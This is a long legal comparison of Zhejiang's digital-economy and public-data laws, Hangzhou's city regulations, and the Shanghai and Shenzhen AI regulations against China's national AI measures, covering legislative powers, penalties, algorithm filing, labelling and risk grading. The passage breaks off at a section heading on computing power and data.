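# Zhejiang's digital-economy and data laws compared with the Shanghai and Shenzhen AI regulations and China's national AI rules

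## Which national rules govern AI in China, and what may a province or city add?

China has no single statute on artificial intelligence. Companies that build or run AI systems there must follow national laws on networks, data and personal information; rules that central government departments have issued since the end of 2021; and regulations that provincial and city legislatures pass for their own territory. Zhejiang, the coastal province south of Shanghai where Alibaba and DeepSeek are based, passed early legislation on the digital economy and data. Shenzhen, the technology centre next to Hong Kong, and Shanghai each passed a regulation on the AI industry itself in 2022.

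Most of the specific duties on AI companies, such as registering an algorithm or labelling a synthetic video, come from the central departments. But provinces also have considerable power on paper to impose duties, and in one respect they have more than the departments.

### The order of legal force

The National People's Congress (the national legislature) ranks these texts in its *Legislation Law of the People's Republic of China* (2023). Laws passed by the Congress or its Standing Committee rank directly below the constitution. A standing committee, whether national or provincial, is the smaller body that legislates between a congress's yearly sessions. The administrative regulations of the State Council, the central cabinet, rank next. The two kinds of text that matter most for AI rank below both. A ministry rule (部门规章) is a binding rule from a central department such as the Cyberspace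 Administration of China, the internet regulator. A local regulation (地方性法规) is a binding law that a provincial or city people's congress or its standing committee passes, valid only in that territory.

The Legislation Law does not rank ministry rules against local regulations. Ministry rules apply nationwide, but under Article 91 a department may not add to anyone's obligations unless a law or a State Council regulation, decision or order authorizes it. This is why the main AI measures open by listing the laws they are based on, including the Cybersecurity Law, the Data Security Law and the Personal Information Protection Law. A provincial legislature does not need this kind of authorization. Under Article 82, it may regulate local matters and legislate on subjects where the state has not yet made a law or a State Council regulation.

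That freedom lasts only until a national law or State Council regulation takes effect. Any local provision that contradicts the national rule is then void, and the local legislature has to amend or repeal it. Local regulations should not, in principle, repeat what higher law already provides, so companies may have to observe a national duty even if the local text omits it.

Article 11 bars local legislatures from making law on some subjects, including crimes and their punishment, the basic tax system, expropriation, court procedure, the basic financial and foreign-trade systems, and "the basic civil system". A province clearly cannot make any use of AI a crime. It is doubtful that a province could write its own rules on who pays when an AI system causes harm or who owns a dataset, since both questions come close to basic civil law.

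When a local regulation conflicts with a ministry rule and it is unclear which applies, the question goes to the State Council under Article 106. The State Council can decide for the local regulation on its own authority, but if it prefers the ministry rule, it must refer the matter to the National People's Congress Standing Committee. This slightly favours the province, because the State Council's support alone is not enough for the ministry rule to apply.

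Local legislatures must also file their regulations in Beijing within 30 days of promulgation. The Legislative Affairs Commission, which reviews filed texts for the Standing Committee, counted 2,309 documents filed in 2025 in its yearly report, *关于2025年备案审查工作情况的报告* (2025). Of these, 888 were regulations of provinces and province-level cities, 1,088 came from lower-ranking cities and autonomous prefectures, 49 came from special economic zones, and 8 came from Shanghai's Pudong district.

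Citizens and organisations sent in 6,705 requests for review that year, while state organs, which have a stronger right to demand one, sent none. Review does lead to corrections. One local regulation required operators of lifts in public places to buy liability insurance, which national law only encouraged. The commission found that this added a duty beyond the higher law, partly because the Insurance Law leaves insurance voluntary unless a law or State Council regulation makes it compulsory, and the legislature agreed to change it. The commission was more lenient on new technology such as self-driving, where higher law often has no rules, and accepted local rules as necessary exploration.

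### What Zhejiang, Shanghai and Shenzhen may each pass

Zhejiang has the ordinary powers of a province. Its congress and standing committee may pass regulations that suit local conditions, provided these do not contravene the constitution, laws or State Council regulations. The standing committee must also approve regulations passed by the province's cities, including Hangzhou, the provincial capital, before they take effect. Under Article 81, it must approve a city's regulation within four months if it finds no conflict with higher law, so the article gives it no ground to refuse merely because it dislikes the policy.

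Cities can also legislate on fewer subjects. The National People's Congress limited them to matters "such as" urban and rural development and management, the protection of nature and historic heritage, and the governance of local communities. None of these headings mentions industry or technology. In July 2026, Hangzhou nonetheless published a draft regulation on promoting its AI industry, according to *人工智能月刊* (2026), a monthly AI bulletin from the law firm Merits & Tree. A regulation like this has to rely on a broad reading of urban development or on the words "such as".

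Shanghai is a city with the rank of a province, so it legislates under the same article as Zhejiang and needs no approval. It can also make regulations for its Pudong district alone, and these may depart from laws, State Council regulations and ministry rules, according to *用好中央立法授权 以高质量法治赋能高质量发展*, an account on the Shanghai justice bureau's website. Shanghai passed 18 Pudong regulations in little more than two years after gaining this power in 2021. All were short, with fewer than 40 articles, and the quickest took two to three months.

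Shenzhen, in Guangdong province, needs approval from the provincial standing committee for an ordinary regulation, as Hangzhou does. Because it has a special economic zone, it may also pass special economic zone regulations under a grant of power from the National People's Congress, and Article 84 does not require provincial approval for these. If such a regulation varies a law, a State Council regulation or a local regulation within the limits of the grant, the variation prevails inside the zone (Article 101), and Shenzhen must explain it when filing the text. Article 101 does not mention ministry rules, which contain most Chinese AI duties. Shenzhen can presumably vary those too, since it would be odd if a city could vary a law but not the ministry rule beneath it.

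### Which penalties local law may set

Under the National People's Congress Standing Committee's *Law of the People's Republic of China on Administrative Penalty* (2021), a legal document's power to create penalties depends on its type.

| Type of text | Penalties it may create where higher law has set none |
|---|---|
| National law | Any, including detention |
| State Council regulation | Any except those restricting personal freedom |
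| Local regulation | Any except those restricting personal freedom and revocation of a business licence |
| Ministry rule | Warning, public notice of criticism, or a fine up to a limit that the State Council sets |

If a law or State Council regulation already sets the penalty for a breach, local legislatures and ministries can only fill in details within the range it sets. A local legislature may add a penalty if the law or regulation sets none, but it must first consult widely, through hearings or similar means, and explain the addition in writing to the body that made the law or regulation.

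A Guangdong guide for enforcement officers, *新行政处罚法理解与适用工作指引*, lists the penalties this leaves to local regulations: confiscation, suspension of production, loss of permits other than the business licence, orders to close, and bans on working in a trade. So on an AI matter that no law or State Council regulation covers, Zhejiang could in principle order a business to close, though a province that competes for AI investment may not want to. The Cyberspace Administration, acting by ministry rule, could create only a warning, a notice of criticism or a capped fine. A company that breaks both a national and a local provision by the same act pays one fine, the heavier of the two.

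### The algorithm recommendation provisions

The first of the three main national measures, the *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions*, has applied since 1 March 2022. In the translation by DigiChina (2022), a Stanford project, it covers online services in mainland China that use any of five types of algorithm to provide information to users: generative or synthetic, personalised recommendation, ranking and selection, search filtering, and dispatching and decision-making. It therefore applies to systems that assign orders to couriers as well as to news feeds and shopping suggestions, and Article 20 requires the platform to protect workers' pay and rest.

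Providers must check their algorithms regularly and may not design them to lead users into addiction or excessive spending. They must tell users that the service uses an algorithm and let them switch off recommendations or choose ones not based on their personal characteristics. They may not charge customers unreasonably different prices based on their habits. If a provider finds synthetic content without a label, it must add one before spreading it further.

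The best-known duty is algorithm filing, which requires providers to register an algorithm's details with the cyberspace authorities. It applies to services "with public opinion properties or having social mobilization capabilities". Within ten working days of starting the service, the provider must submit its name, the type of algorithm, the field of use, a self-assessment report and the text it plans to publish. If the papers are complete, the authorities have 30 working days to issue a filing number, which the provider must then display on its website or app. These services must also undergo a security assessment.

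Much depends on how broadly that phrase about public opinion applies. An earlier rule on security assessments lists forums, chat groups, short video, live streaming, mini-programs and any other service that gives the public a channel for opinion or can mobilise people. In *企业如何正确认识算法备案?*, the lawyers Wang and Yang advise companies to read the phrase broadly, because any service that provides information to the public may qualify.

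The Cyberspace Administration coordinates enforcement alongside the telecommunications, police and market regulators. The Cyberspace Administration of China's *互联网信息服务算法推荐管理规定* (2021) gives the local branches of all four the same work in their own areas, and provincial cyberspace offices also handle filings. A company in Hangzhou may therefore deal mostly with Zhejiang officials, even though all its duties under these rules are national.

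The penalties are light. If a provider fails to file or commits certain other breaches, the authorities apply any penalty in existing laws. If there is none, they warn or publicly criticise the provider and order it to correct the fault. If it refuses or the case is serious, they suspend its information updates and fine it 10,000 to 100,000 yuan, at most about 14,000 US dollars. For breaches of other articles, including those on security assessment and price discrimination, the provisions only refer to other laws and rules.

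### The deep synthesis provisions

The second measure, *互联网信息服务深度合成管理规定* (2022), took effect on 10 January 2023. The Cyberspace Administration of China issued it jointly with the industry and police ministries. It covers deep synthesis, the official term for using deep learning, virtual reality and similar techniques to produce text, images, audio, video or virtual scenes. This includes chatbots, face-swapping tools and voice-cloning tools. The provisions bind both the company that offers the service and its "technical supporters", so a firm that only supplies the model to another company's app has duties of its own.

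The labelling rules are stricter here. Every output must carry a technical mark that does not interfere with use. Where the public could be misled, five groups of services also need a conspicuous label: those that generate text imitating a human writer or speaker, those that synthesise or imitate voices, those that generate or alter faces and bodies, those that create realistic immersive scenes, and any others that generate or substantially change content. Nobody may remove or hide the labels.

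Providers must verify users' real identities, by phone number or identity card for example, before letting them publish. They must also review users' inputs and the tool's outputs, by machine or by hand. Providers and technical supporters must keep training data secure and follow personal-information law where the data contains personal information. If a tool edits a face or voice, they must prompt the user to inform the person being edited and get their separate consent. Tools that generate faces or voices, or scenes that may involve national security or the national image, need a security assessment. The algorithm-filing rules in the 2022 provisions also apply, including to technical supporters.

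The provisions set no fines of their own and refer to existing laws. But regulators that find a substantial security risk may require a company to suspend updates, new accounts or other services. App stores must also check that an app has completed its assessment and filing, and may have to remove it if it has not. *生成式人工智能服务算法备案和安全评估要求初步分析* (Xie and Zhao, 2023) reports that on 31 July 2023 a leading app-store operator, citing these provisions, announced the removal of nearly 100 apps offering ChatGPT-related services. For a small developer, removal from the store is likely to cost more than a fine of 100,000 yuan.

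### The interim measures for generative AI services

The Cyberspace Administration and six other central bodies issued the third measure, the *生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法* (Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services), in July 2023, three months after the public draft. It took effect on 15 August and applies to services that offer generated text, images, audio, video or other content to the public in mainland China. Companies, universities and other bodies that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public there are exempt, so the measure doesn't cover a bank's internal coding assistant or a laboratory's unreleased model.

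Article 3 calls for "inclusive and prudent" supervision (包容审慎), the official principle of giving new industries room to develop before regulating them strictly. It also calls for graded supervision, with strictness depending on the application's type and risk. Article 4 is stricter about content, which must uphold "socialist core values" and may not incite subversion or separatism, promote terrorism or ethnic hatred, or contain violence, pornography or false and harmful information. Providers must also take effective steps to prevent discrimination by ethnicity, belief, sex, age, occupation or health, including when they choose training data and design algorithms. DigiChina's comparison of drafts shows that regulators had deleted a ban on discriminatory user tags from the algorithm provisions eighteen months earlier.

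Article 17 again requires services with public-opinion properties to undergo a security assessment and file their algorithms, which Xie and Zhao call the core regulatory requirement. A national standard gives more detail on training data. *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence*, a translation from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points to the standard's procedures for excluding personal information and copyrighted works unless the developer has explicit permission. The translators doubt that the stricter parts are enforceable, given the competition among Chinese developers and how quickly they release models.

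Like all ministry rules, the interim measures can only apply the penalties in their parent laws or add warnings, criticism and capped fines. Enforcement has nevertheless grown. According to Merits & Tree, the Cyberspace Administration and its local offices acted against more than 14,000 websites, apps, agents and other AI products in the first phase of a campaign that began in April 2026. They targeted problems including missing model filings, missing labels and weak content filters. Zhejiang's office concentrated on models' ability to screen content, the safety of training data and data poisoning. The total counts removed apps and minor corrections together, so it shows the campaign's breadth better than its severity.

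### What has joined them since

Separate national rules cover the labelling of AI-generated content. The Cyberspace Administration, also translated as the China Internet Information Office, issued the *Measures for Identifying Synthetic Content Generated by Artificial Intelligence* (2025) in March 2025, and they have applied since September. The main distinction is between explicit labels, which are words, sounds or graphics that users can plainly perceive, and implicit labels, which are in the file's data, according to *9月起施行！网信办发布AI生成合成内容标识办法*, a Chinese explainer that reprints the measures. The State Administration for Market Regulation's *人工智能生成合成内容标识方法* (2025), a national standard with the technical details, took effect on 1 September 2025.

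The regulator published the labelling measures through a notice to provincial offices, but the Legislation Law requires a signed order for a ministry rule. If the measures are therefore an ordinary normative document, they cannot create penalties, and a missing label can be punished only under the older measures or the laws above them.

In October 2025 the National People's Congress Standing Committee amended the Cybersecurity Law, effective January 2026. A new article commits the state to supporting AI research, training data and computing power, and to improving ethics rules, risk monitoring and safety supervision. It places few direct duties on companies, but government departments can build on it because it mentions AI in a law.

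Trial measures on AI ethics review followed in April 2026. CSET's *(Trial) Measures for Artificial Intelligence Technology Ethics Management Services* translates the draft, which required companies and universities to set up an ethics review committee or outsource the review. The draft covered research and development that might pose risks to health, human dignity, public order or the environment. If the final text kept that scope, it applies to unreleased models that the generative AI measures do not cover.

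The newest rules, the interim measures on human-like interactive services, were issued by five departments, again led by the Cyberspace Administration, and took effect on 15 July 2026. As Merits & Tree summarise them, providers may not deliberately blur the line between human and machine, or design services to replace real social contact, control users psychologically or induce dependence. They also may not exploit a user's illness or age to prompt unreasonable spending. The measures include special protections for minors and older people, and a provider cannot escape liability by blaming the machine's "autonomous behaviour".

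### The national AI law

All these measures regulate particular services or risks. A general law is in preparation, but progress looks slower than the official statements suggest. On 3 November 2026 Wang Ruomeng, a deputy department head at the National Development and Reform Commission, the central planning agency, said the government would speed up "basic and comprehensive" AI legislation and promised separate legislation on data, computing power, algorithms and key uses of AI. Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026), published the next day, reported that China still had no dedicated national AI law. The agency had made a similar promise on 31 July, and the State Council had put faster work on a comprehensive law on its 2026 agenda, according to MLex's *China State Council puts AI, cybersecurity legislation on 2026 agenda*.

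In its 2026 legislative plan, revised that April, the National People's Congress Standing Committee (2026) listed 15 bills for continued review and 19 for a first reading, none of which is an AI law. The "healthy development of AI" appears only among the preparatory projects, which the responsible bodies are to research and draft, and which will be reviewed if circumstances allow. A bill normally needs three readings in the Standing Committee, or two where there is broad agreement. China is therefore unlikely to have an AI law before 2027 unless the committee uses its one-reading procedure, which is for narrow or urgent bills and would be a strange choice for a comprehensive law.

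## What do Zhejiang's digital-economy and data laws require, and where do they touch AI?

Zhejiang has no provincial regulation specifically on artificial intelligence. Its two provincial laws in the field cover the digital economy and public data, which is data that government bodies and public-service organisations collect in their work. Both laws mostly set duties for government departments. The stricter local rules on AI products come from Hangzhou, whose legislature has regulated self-driving vehicles, data trading and robots.

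### The Digital Economy Promotion Regulations

The standing committee of Zhejiang's people's congress passed the *Digital Economy Promotion Regulations* (浙江省数字经济促进条例) on 24 December 2020, and they took effect on 1 March 2021. They were China's first regional law devoted to the digital economy, according to Feng's *Zhejiang province approves China's first local law focusing on the digital economy*. Tian Ning, chairman of the Hangzhou cloud company Panshi, said the law would "fully activate governments of all levels". That description is fair, since most of the 62 articles require provincial, city and county governments to plan, fund or coordinate something. Chinese lawyers call this kind of law a promotion regulation because it mainly directs government departments to support an industry and places few duties on companies.

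The regulations mention AI in three articles but don't define it. Article 11 lists it among eight kinds of new infrastructure that governments should build, alongside connected vehicles and blockchain. Article 25 directs governments to spread AI through other industries, along with cloud computing, big data and the internet of things. Under Article 50, the province may put AI products and services in its catalogue for centralised government purchasing. It also lets public buyers, with approval, skip open tendering for first-of-their-kind equipment and first versions of software, even above the value at which tendering normally applies. Article 50 is probably the most useful of the three for a young AI company, because it can bring a first customer.

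The chapter on data is more demanding, though mainly for officials. Under Article 20 of the regulations, public bodies must share data with one another and may use the data they receive only for their own duties. Public bodies must also open data to the public, sorted by type and sensitivity. Whoever collects the data is responsible for its accuracy and must correct errors by a deadline if the data department asks. Officials who fail to share, open or correct data face discipline in serious cases. Companies face much weaker requirements. Under Article 21, governments are to "guide" companies to open their own data, and Articles 19 and 22 require companies to handle data lawfully and keep it secure, which national law already requires.

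Article 43 commits governments to inclusive and prudent supervision of new technologies and business models. It sets no grace period and exempts no one from any rule, so a company could not rely on it against a regulator. Article 44 requires internet platforms to meet their obligations on product quality, consumer protection, personal information, labour rights and several other matters "according to law and contract". Platforms must also have rules, a credit system for user accounts and a complaints procedure. Article 57 lets them buy work-injury insurance on its own for drivers and couriers, and the insurance agencies must accept it.

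The regulations also protect people whose efforts to promote the digital economy go wrong. They escape a negative evaluation if they meet all five conditions in Article 58:

- the work followed a direction of reform that the state or province had set;
- it broke no prohibition or obligation in laws and regulations;
- the decision followed lawful procedure;
- those responsible were diligent and sought no private gain;
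- they made good the losses, removed the ill effects or stopped the harm.

The article covers "units and individuals", but it mostly matters to officials who back a failed pilot or a poor investment. Its second condition refers to laws and regulations (法律、法规) but not to government rules (规章), which Article 18 lists separately. On a strict reading, an official who broke a ministry rule, such as one on AI, would still meet the condition, though it would be risky to rely on that argument.

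Zhejiang has the power to create penalties, but the regulations set only one fine of their own, in Article 60, and it applies to builders. Where the land-use plan requires it, new or extended buildings must have room for mobile base stations and their ducts, power lines and earthing. A builder who doesn't comply gets a deadline to correct the fault and is fined 50,000 to 200,000 yuan (about 7,000 to 28,000 US dollars) only after missing it. For other violations, Article 59 refers to the penalties in national laws and State Council regulations. An AI developer in Hangzhou could comply with the regulations without changing its models.

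### Public data as training data

Zhejiang's full provincial congress, not just its standing committee, passed the Public Data Regulations (浙江省公共数据条例) in January 2022. They took effect on 1 March that year, according to Zhejiang Online's report from the session. Hangzhou's data administration still cited them as a legal basis in July 2024, and there is no sign of an amendment since. The province and its cities have set out the working detail in related documents.

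Developers can obtain public data in two ways, the simpler of which is open data. Provincial measures from 2020 divide public data into unconditional, limited and no-access groups, according to *Zhejiang unveils guideline to regulate public data accessibility* (2020). Data on healthcare, public safety and urban governance has priority for opening, and weather, transport and environmental data should also be open. Hangzhou's detailed rules on opening public data, from 2024, apply this scheme to water, electricity, gas and public-transport operators as well as government offices. The data they publish must be raw, machine-readable and reusable. Anyone who wants limited-access data must apply for it, and the body that holds the data reviews the request and later checks how the applicant uses it. Such data suits traffic or weather models, but city departments are unlikely to have enough text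 for a general language model.

The other way is a licence, which Chinese texts call authorised operation (授权运营). A government lets a company process public data that is not simply open and sell the resulting products. Zhejiang's trial measures on licensing public data have governed this since 1 September 2023. Their slogan is that raw data does not leave the secure domain and is "usable but not visible". Data in the no-access group cannot be licensed.

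Suppose a company wants to build a credit-scoring model from business records that several departments hold. It waits for the data department to announce that the field is open for licensing, then applies with its latest audit report, a security pledge and an assessment of its own risks. The trial measures require it to have had no network or data security incident in the past three years and to have experience with systems that meet the third level of China's network-security protection scheme. If the government approves the application, the two sides sign an agreement that normally lasts no more than three years.

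All the work then happens inside a secure computing environment that the government runs. The company's staff register under their real names, sign confidentiality agreements and never see the raw data. They train and test the model on sampled, de-identified records. With permission, they can bring in data the company has lawfully obtained elsewhere and combine it with these records. If records involve identifiable people or trade secrets, the company needs either de-identified versions or the consent of those affected. It may not get that consent through a blanket or forced agreement.

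The most important restrictions for AI apply when the model is finished. Under the same measures, the data department reviews every product before it leaves the environment, and blocks any from which a reversible model or algorithm could recover the original data. Once outside, the product may be used only for purposes the department has approved. A scoring model with a fixed purpose can meet these terms. A large generative model would have more trouble, since such models sometimes reproduce passages from their training data and their developers seldom know every use in advance. So the scheme offers little to a company like DeepSeek that wants training data for a general model, but more to firms that build narrow tools for banks, hospitals or insurers. A licensee that breaks the agreement loses access until it fixes the problem, and loses its licence if it doesn't.

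Hangzhou's 2023 plan for licensing public data called for a working platform and a first list of fields by the end of 2023, and a body of marketable products by the end of 2025. *Multiple places announce new policies to explore the value of public data* (2025) lists Zhejiang among the regions that introduced new policies in the third quarter of 2025, so the provincial measures may have changed since the plan. National trial rules on licensing public data now apply as well. Under these rules, data that one department received from another can be licensed only with the other department's consent, which limits what a single department can offer.

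### Hangzhou's regulations on vehicles, data trading and robots

Hangzhou's regulations need provincial approval. The provincial congress and its standing committee have approved 519 city regulations since 2006, according to the province's legal newspaper, 浙江法治报 (2026). Three of Hangzhou's regulations concern AI or the data it needs, and the province approved each within about three months of the city's vote.

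| Hangzhou regulation | City passed it | Province approved it | In force from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connected vehicles | 29 December 2023 | 29 March 2024 | 1 May 2024 |
| Data trading | 30 October 2024 | 19 December 2024 | 1 March 2025 |
| Embodied robots | 29 December 2025 | 26 March 2026 | 1 May 2026 |

Hangzhou's connected-vehicle regulations impose much stricter requirements on companies than either provincial law. They cover self-driving cars and the small cabless vehicles that deliver parcels, patrol or sweep streets. Before using a public road, a company must submit a safety declaration and have the city's industry department confirm it. Cars and their operators must meet national conditions. Hangzhou added its own conditions for cabless vehicles, including remote monitoring with emergency takeover and the means to pay damages.

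Article 13 of these regulations puts graded supervision into practice. A company may move to riskier tests only after testing for a set distance or time at a lower level of risk. During that period, the vehicle must have had no serious traffic offences, caused no accidents, and needed human drivers to take over no more often than the city allows. To carry passengers or goods on a trial basis, the vehicle must have no traffic offences at all on its record. The company must also report software updates that may affect the vehicle's performance, and the city can require a new confirmation if an update may affect safety. These update rules could become the regulations' heaviest requirement for companies that often retrain their driving models.

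After a crash, the company must stop the vehicle and call the police at once. It has 24 hours to hand over data covering at least the 90 seconds before the accident, including the driving mode and video from inside and outside the vehicle, and it must keep that data for a year. The city can suspend a company's trials on any of eleven grounds, such as failing to upload data or to report an update. It can end them if, for instance, the vehicle is mainly to blame for a death or serious injury. The regulations set no fines, but losing access to the roads probably matters more to a self-driving company than a fine of the size Zhejiang set for builders.

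The data-trading regulations have no chapter on legal liability, and many of their 37 articles begin with words like "encourage" or "support". Article 11 is an exception because it gives companies specific rights. If a company's lawful processing substantially changes the content or value of data, the company may hold, use and commercially exploit the result, unless the law or a contract provides otherwise. Companies may also process data that is already lawfully public, as long as they collect it lawfully and don't harm the public interest or other people's rights. This would help a developer who trains on public web pages, though it doesn't settle whether a copyright owner could object.

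Article 11 also comes close to basic civil law, on which local legislatures cannot legislate. The drafters avoided the word "ownership", and the province approved the text, so it presumably saw no conflict with higher law. It is less clear how much weight a court would give these rights against someone who never signed a contract. Zhejiang has also approached this problem through intellectual property, by registering rights in data under a pilot that two national agencies authorised. China Daily interviewed a businessperson who was still trying to work out how to protect their company's rights under the pilot.

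Article 34 of the data-trading regulations allows a regulatory sandbox, a limited, supervised trial with some ordinary requirements relaxed. Districts may use it to test new ways of trading data, but only if laws and regulations do not already forbid them. This gives companies some reassurance about practices the rules do not cover, but it does not exempt them from national rules that already apply.

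Hangzhou's robot regulations were the first in China on embodied AI, which is AI that acts through a physical body. The city had a clear commercial reason to go first. *China's first local law to boost embodied AI robotics passed in Hangzhou* reports that its companies, including Unitree, hold over 80 per cent of the Chinese market for four-legged robots and over half the market for humanoids. In their explanation of the draft, the city's drafters cited companies' growing calls for policy support and a need for stable, predictable rules.

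Chinese law had no agreed definition of an embodied AI robot, so the drafters wrote one. The 2025 draft defines it as an agent with a physical body that interacts with its real surroundings in real time and combines perception, cognition, decision and action to carry out complex tasks. This would exclude a chatbot, and probably also a factory arm that repeats a fixed movement. The regulations as passed encourage government purchasing and first-use trials, and they require graded supervision. They also provide for a sandbox and for "coding traceability", according to *China's first embodied AI robotics regulation takes effect in Hangzhou* (2026). Coding traceability presumably means that each robot carries a code the authorities can use to trace it. The draft had a chapter on safety management but none on legal liability, so penalties for an unsafe robot would have had to come mainly from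 other laws.

### What the province does by policy document

The provincial government has addressed AI itself through policy documents, which it can issue and change without the legislature. In 2025 it published 27 measures to support the industry, according to China Daily's *Zhejiang releases measures to support AI industry*. Buyers of smart glasses, home robots and similar devices can get a subsidy of up to 15 per cent of the price, capped at 2,000 yuan per item. The province wants its larger core AI companies to earn a total of more than 1 trillion yuan (about 140 billion US dollars) a year by 2027 and more than 1.2 trillion by 2030. The 2030 target is only a fifth higher, so most of the growth would have to come by 2027.

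Two more documents followed in early 2026. On 27 January five provincial departments issued an action plan for AI terminals (devices with AI built in), according to *Zhejiang to advance AI terminal industry* (2026). *Zhejiang issues AI standardization guide* (2026) describes a plan for a full set of AI standards by 2027. Targets and subsidies need frequent revision, which may be why the province keeps them out of legislation. As a result, companies have no legal claim to support if the government withdraws it.

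Zhejiang has no publicly known plan for a provincial AI regulation, though it may be preparing one. Hangzhou has a draft regulation on the AI industry, so for now the city is ahead of the province here too.

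## How do the Shanghai and Shenzhen AI regulations differ from Zhejiang's laws and from each other?

Shanghai and Shenzhen each passed a law specifically on AI that defines the technology and has a chapter on governing it, whereas Zhejiang's digital-economy regulations mention AI in only three articles. But all of them are promotion regulations. Most of the two cities' articles direct departments to fund research, attract staff, build computing capacity or find uses for AI. They add few duties for companies and no new fines.

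Shenzhen's standing committee passed its AI regulations on 30 August 2022, and they took effect on 1 November. Shanghai's committee passed its regulations on 22 September, and they took effect on 1 October. Shenzhen's official explanation, included in CSET's *Regulations for the Promotion of the Artificial Intelligence Industry in Shenzhen* (2022), calls the city's regulations China's first special legislation for the AI industry. Shanghai's were the first at provincial level, according to Xinhua's *Shanghai municipal legislature rolls out regulation to promote AI industry development* (2022).

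The Shanghai and Shenzhen regulations both predate ChatGPT. In *AI立法地方探路* (2026), an article in the state news weekly 瞭望, the legal scholar Wen Yuheng says that large models had not yet reached the public at the time and that legislators mainly wanted to get the industry going. This may be why neither regulation mentions generative AI, although both ban the misuse of deep synthesis.

Shenzhen's Article 2 defines AI as using computers, or equipment they control, to simulate, extend or expand human intelligence by sensing the environment, acquiring knowledge and making deductions. The Shanghai Municipal People's Congress' *Regulations of Shanghai Municipality on Promoting the Development of the Artificial Intelligence Sector* (2022) use a similar definition, but include theories and methods as well as working systems. Article 71 adds a list of technologies from a State Council plan, from machine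 learning to virtual reality. Either definition would cover a chatbot, a self-driving car and probably a spam filter. Such broad definitions do little harm when a law mainly offers support, but they make companies' duties harder to determine.

Some of the support is concrete. Both cities must regularly publish lists of tasks for which they want AI products (Article 43 in Shenzhen, Article 48 in Shanghai). A Shenzhen legislative official told the magazine 瞭望 that central ministries had only encouraged such lists, while the city legally required its government to publish them. Shanghai's Article 47 lets public buyers, with approval, skip open tendering for innovative products, much as Zhejiang's regulations do.

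### Risk grades that still lack detailed rules

Shenzhen's Article 66 requires supervision graded by risk. High-risk applications need an assessment beforehand and risk warnings, while low- and moderate-risk applications need disclosure beforehand and tracking afterwards. Shanghai's Article 65 treats low- and medium-risk products in almost the same way, but high-risk products go on a list, and officials review whether they comply with principles such as necessity, legitimacy and controllability.

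Neither regulation defines high risk or specifies what a company must disclose and to whom. Each leaves these details to separate measures that its city government is to write, with no deadline. Four years later, neither government appears to have issued them. Shenzhen's legislative plan for 2026 includes 13 draft regulations and nine government rules, none of them on grading AI, though the measures could be among another 35 projects in reserve. The evidence for Shanghai is weaker. 看看新闻Knews' *贡献“上海方案” 以AI之力促全球普惠向善* (2026), a July report on the city's AI governance, still described the grading system in the words of the 2022 regulation and mentioned no later measures.

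Neither city seems to have amended its AI regulations. Shenzhen amended its connected-vehicle regulations in May 2026, but its AI regulations are not among the six that its government planned to revise this year. Shanghai's policy library recorded no amendment as of December 2024. In October 2026, 瞭望 treated both cities' 2022 risk models as current.

The missing grading measures also affect Shenzhen's most unusual provision, Article 44, which requires the city to allow trials of some AI products before China has a standard for them. The product must be low-risk, have no national or local standard, and meet an advanced international standard or specification. It must not involve national security, the public interest or people's physical safety. A camera system that sorts fruit by quality might qualify, if a suitable international standard exists. But without the grading measures, its maker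 can't be sure that officials will agree it is low-risk, and "public interest" is broad enough to justify many refusals. The article also doesn't specify who approves trials, how long they can last or who is liable if something goes wrong.

Shanghai's equivalents are more tentative. Article 9 encourages any AI activity that national or local rules do not explicitly prohibit, and asks the economy and informatization department to explore a negative list of prohibited activities. Article 65 mentions a regulatory sandbox. The Chinese text uses the verb 探索 (explore) for both, so officials could arguably comply by just studying the ideas. A negative list would probably help companies more than the sandbox, because they could check it before spending money on a product.

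### Ethics committees and explanations of algorithms

Shenzhen's Article 65 requires the city government to set up an AI ethics committee. Its duties include drafting ethical norms, studying how algorithms affect employment and personal information, and publishing guidance for companies. It also assesses and supervises how companies follow the norms. The city's industry and information technology bureau does the committee's daily work, and Article 6 makes the same bureau responsible for developing the AI industry. Article 70 lets people report ethical violations to that bureau or to industry organisations. Officials responsible for helping AI companies grow may be reluctant to act on those reports.

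Under Article 66, Shanghai's committee consists of experts and mostly advises. It drafts guidelines, offers consultations and assesses the risks of AI in fields such as health and public safety. It has no duty to supervise individual companies.

The two cities also differ on explaining algorithms. Shenzhen's Article 71 requires providers whose algorithms serve public decision-making, or commercial fields that involve the public interest, to explain those algorithms in a way the public can easily understand. A system that allocates school places would clearly fall under this rule and a film recommender probably wouldn't, but it is unclear whether credit scoring would. The article gives individuals no right to an explanation of their own case, so a rejected loan applicant might learn only how the system works in general.

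Shanghai's Article 16 only encourages companies whose models involve the public interest to send the authorities an evaluation report and explain the model's basic principles and purpose. The article also tells departments to explore a filing system for models that have undergone testing and evaluation, with attention to their datasets, design and training. Unlike the compulsory national algorithm filing, Shanghai's version would follow a voluntary test. The filing system appears beside provisions on trading models and a catalogue of recommended ones, so it may be meant mainly to reassure buyers.

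### Banned conduct without new fines

Under Shenzhen's Article 72, anyone who researches or applies AI must carry out an ethics and security review and assess the risks to national interests, public security, commercial order and personal rights. This requirement also covers unreleased models, which the 2023 national generative AI measures do not cover. Article 69 requires AI companies to include ethics in their staff codes and training.

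Shenzhen's Article 72 bans products that endanger national security, the public interest or people's physical and mental health. It also bans privacy violations, several kinds of discrimination, and price discrimination based on a customer's habits or ability to pay. Shanghai's Article 67 has a similar list, but adds age and occupation to the banned grounds of discrimination and also covers monopoly and unfair competition. Much of this was already illegal. For example, the national algorithm provisions had restricted price discrimination since March 2022.

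A company that breaks Shenzhen's bans faces penalties under laws that apply throughout China, namely the Civil Code and the laws on security, personal information and consumer protection. On a strict reading, this penalty clause covers only banned conduct, so a company that skips its risk assessment or staff training would break the regulations without facing any penalty under them. Shanghai's regulations have no penalty article, although the Shanghai Municipal People's Congress could have created some fines.

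Shanghai regulates some uses of AI that Shenzhen does not. Under Article 69 of Shanghai's regulations, employers that use AI to help hire, promote, schedule or discipline workers may not set discriminatory conditions. Article 68 requires companies that provide biometric identification, such as face recognition, and their technical suppliers to have technical safeguards and a system for managing their algorithms. Article 70 requires automated public services to offer alternatives where older people, disabled people, women or children need them.

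### Computing power and data

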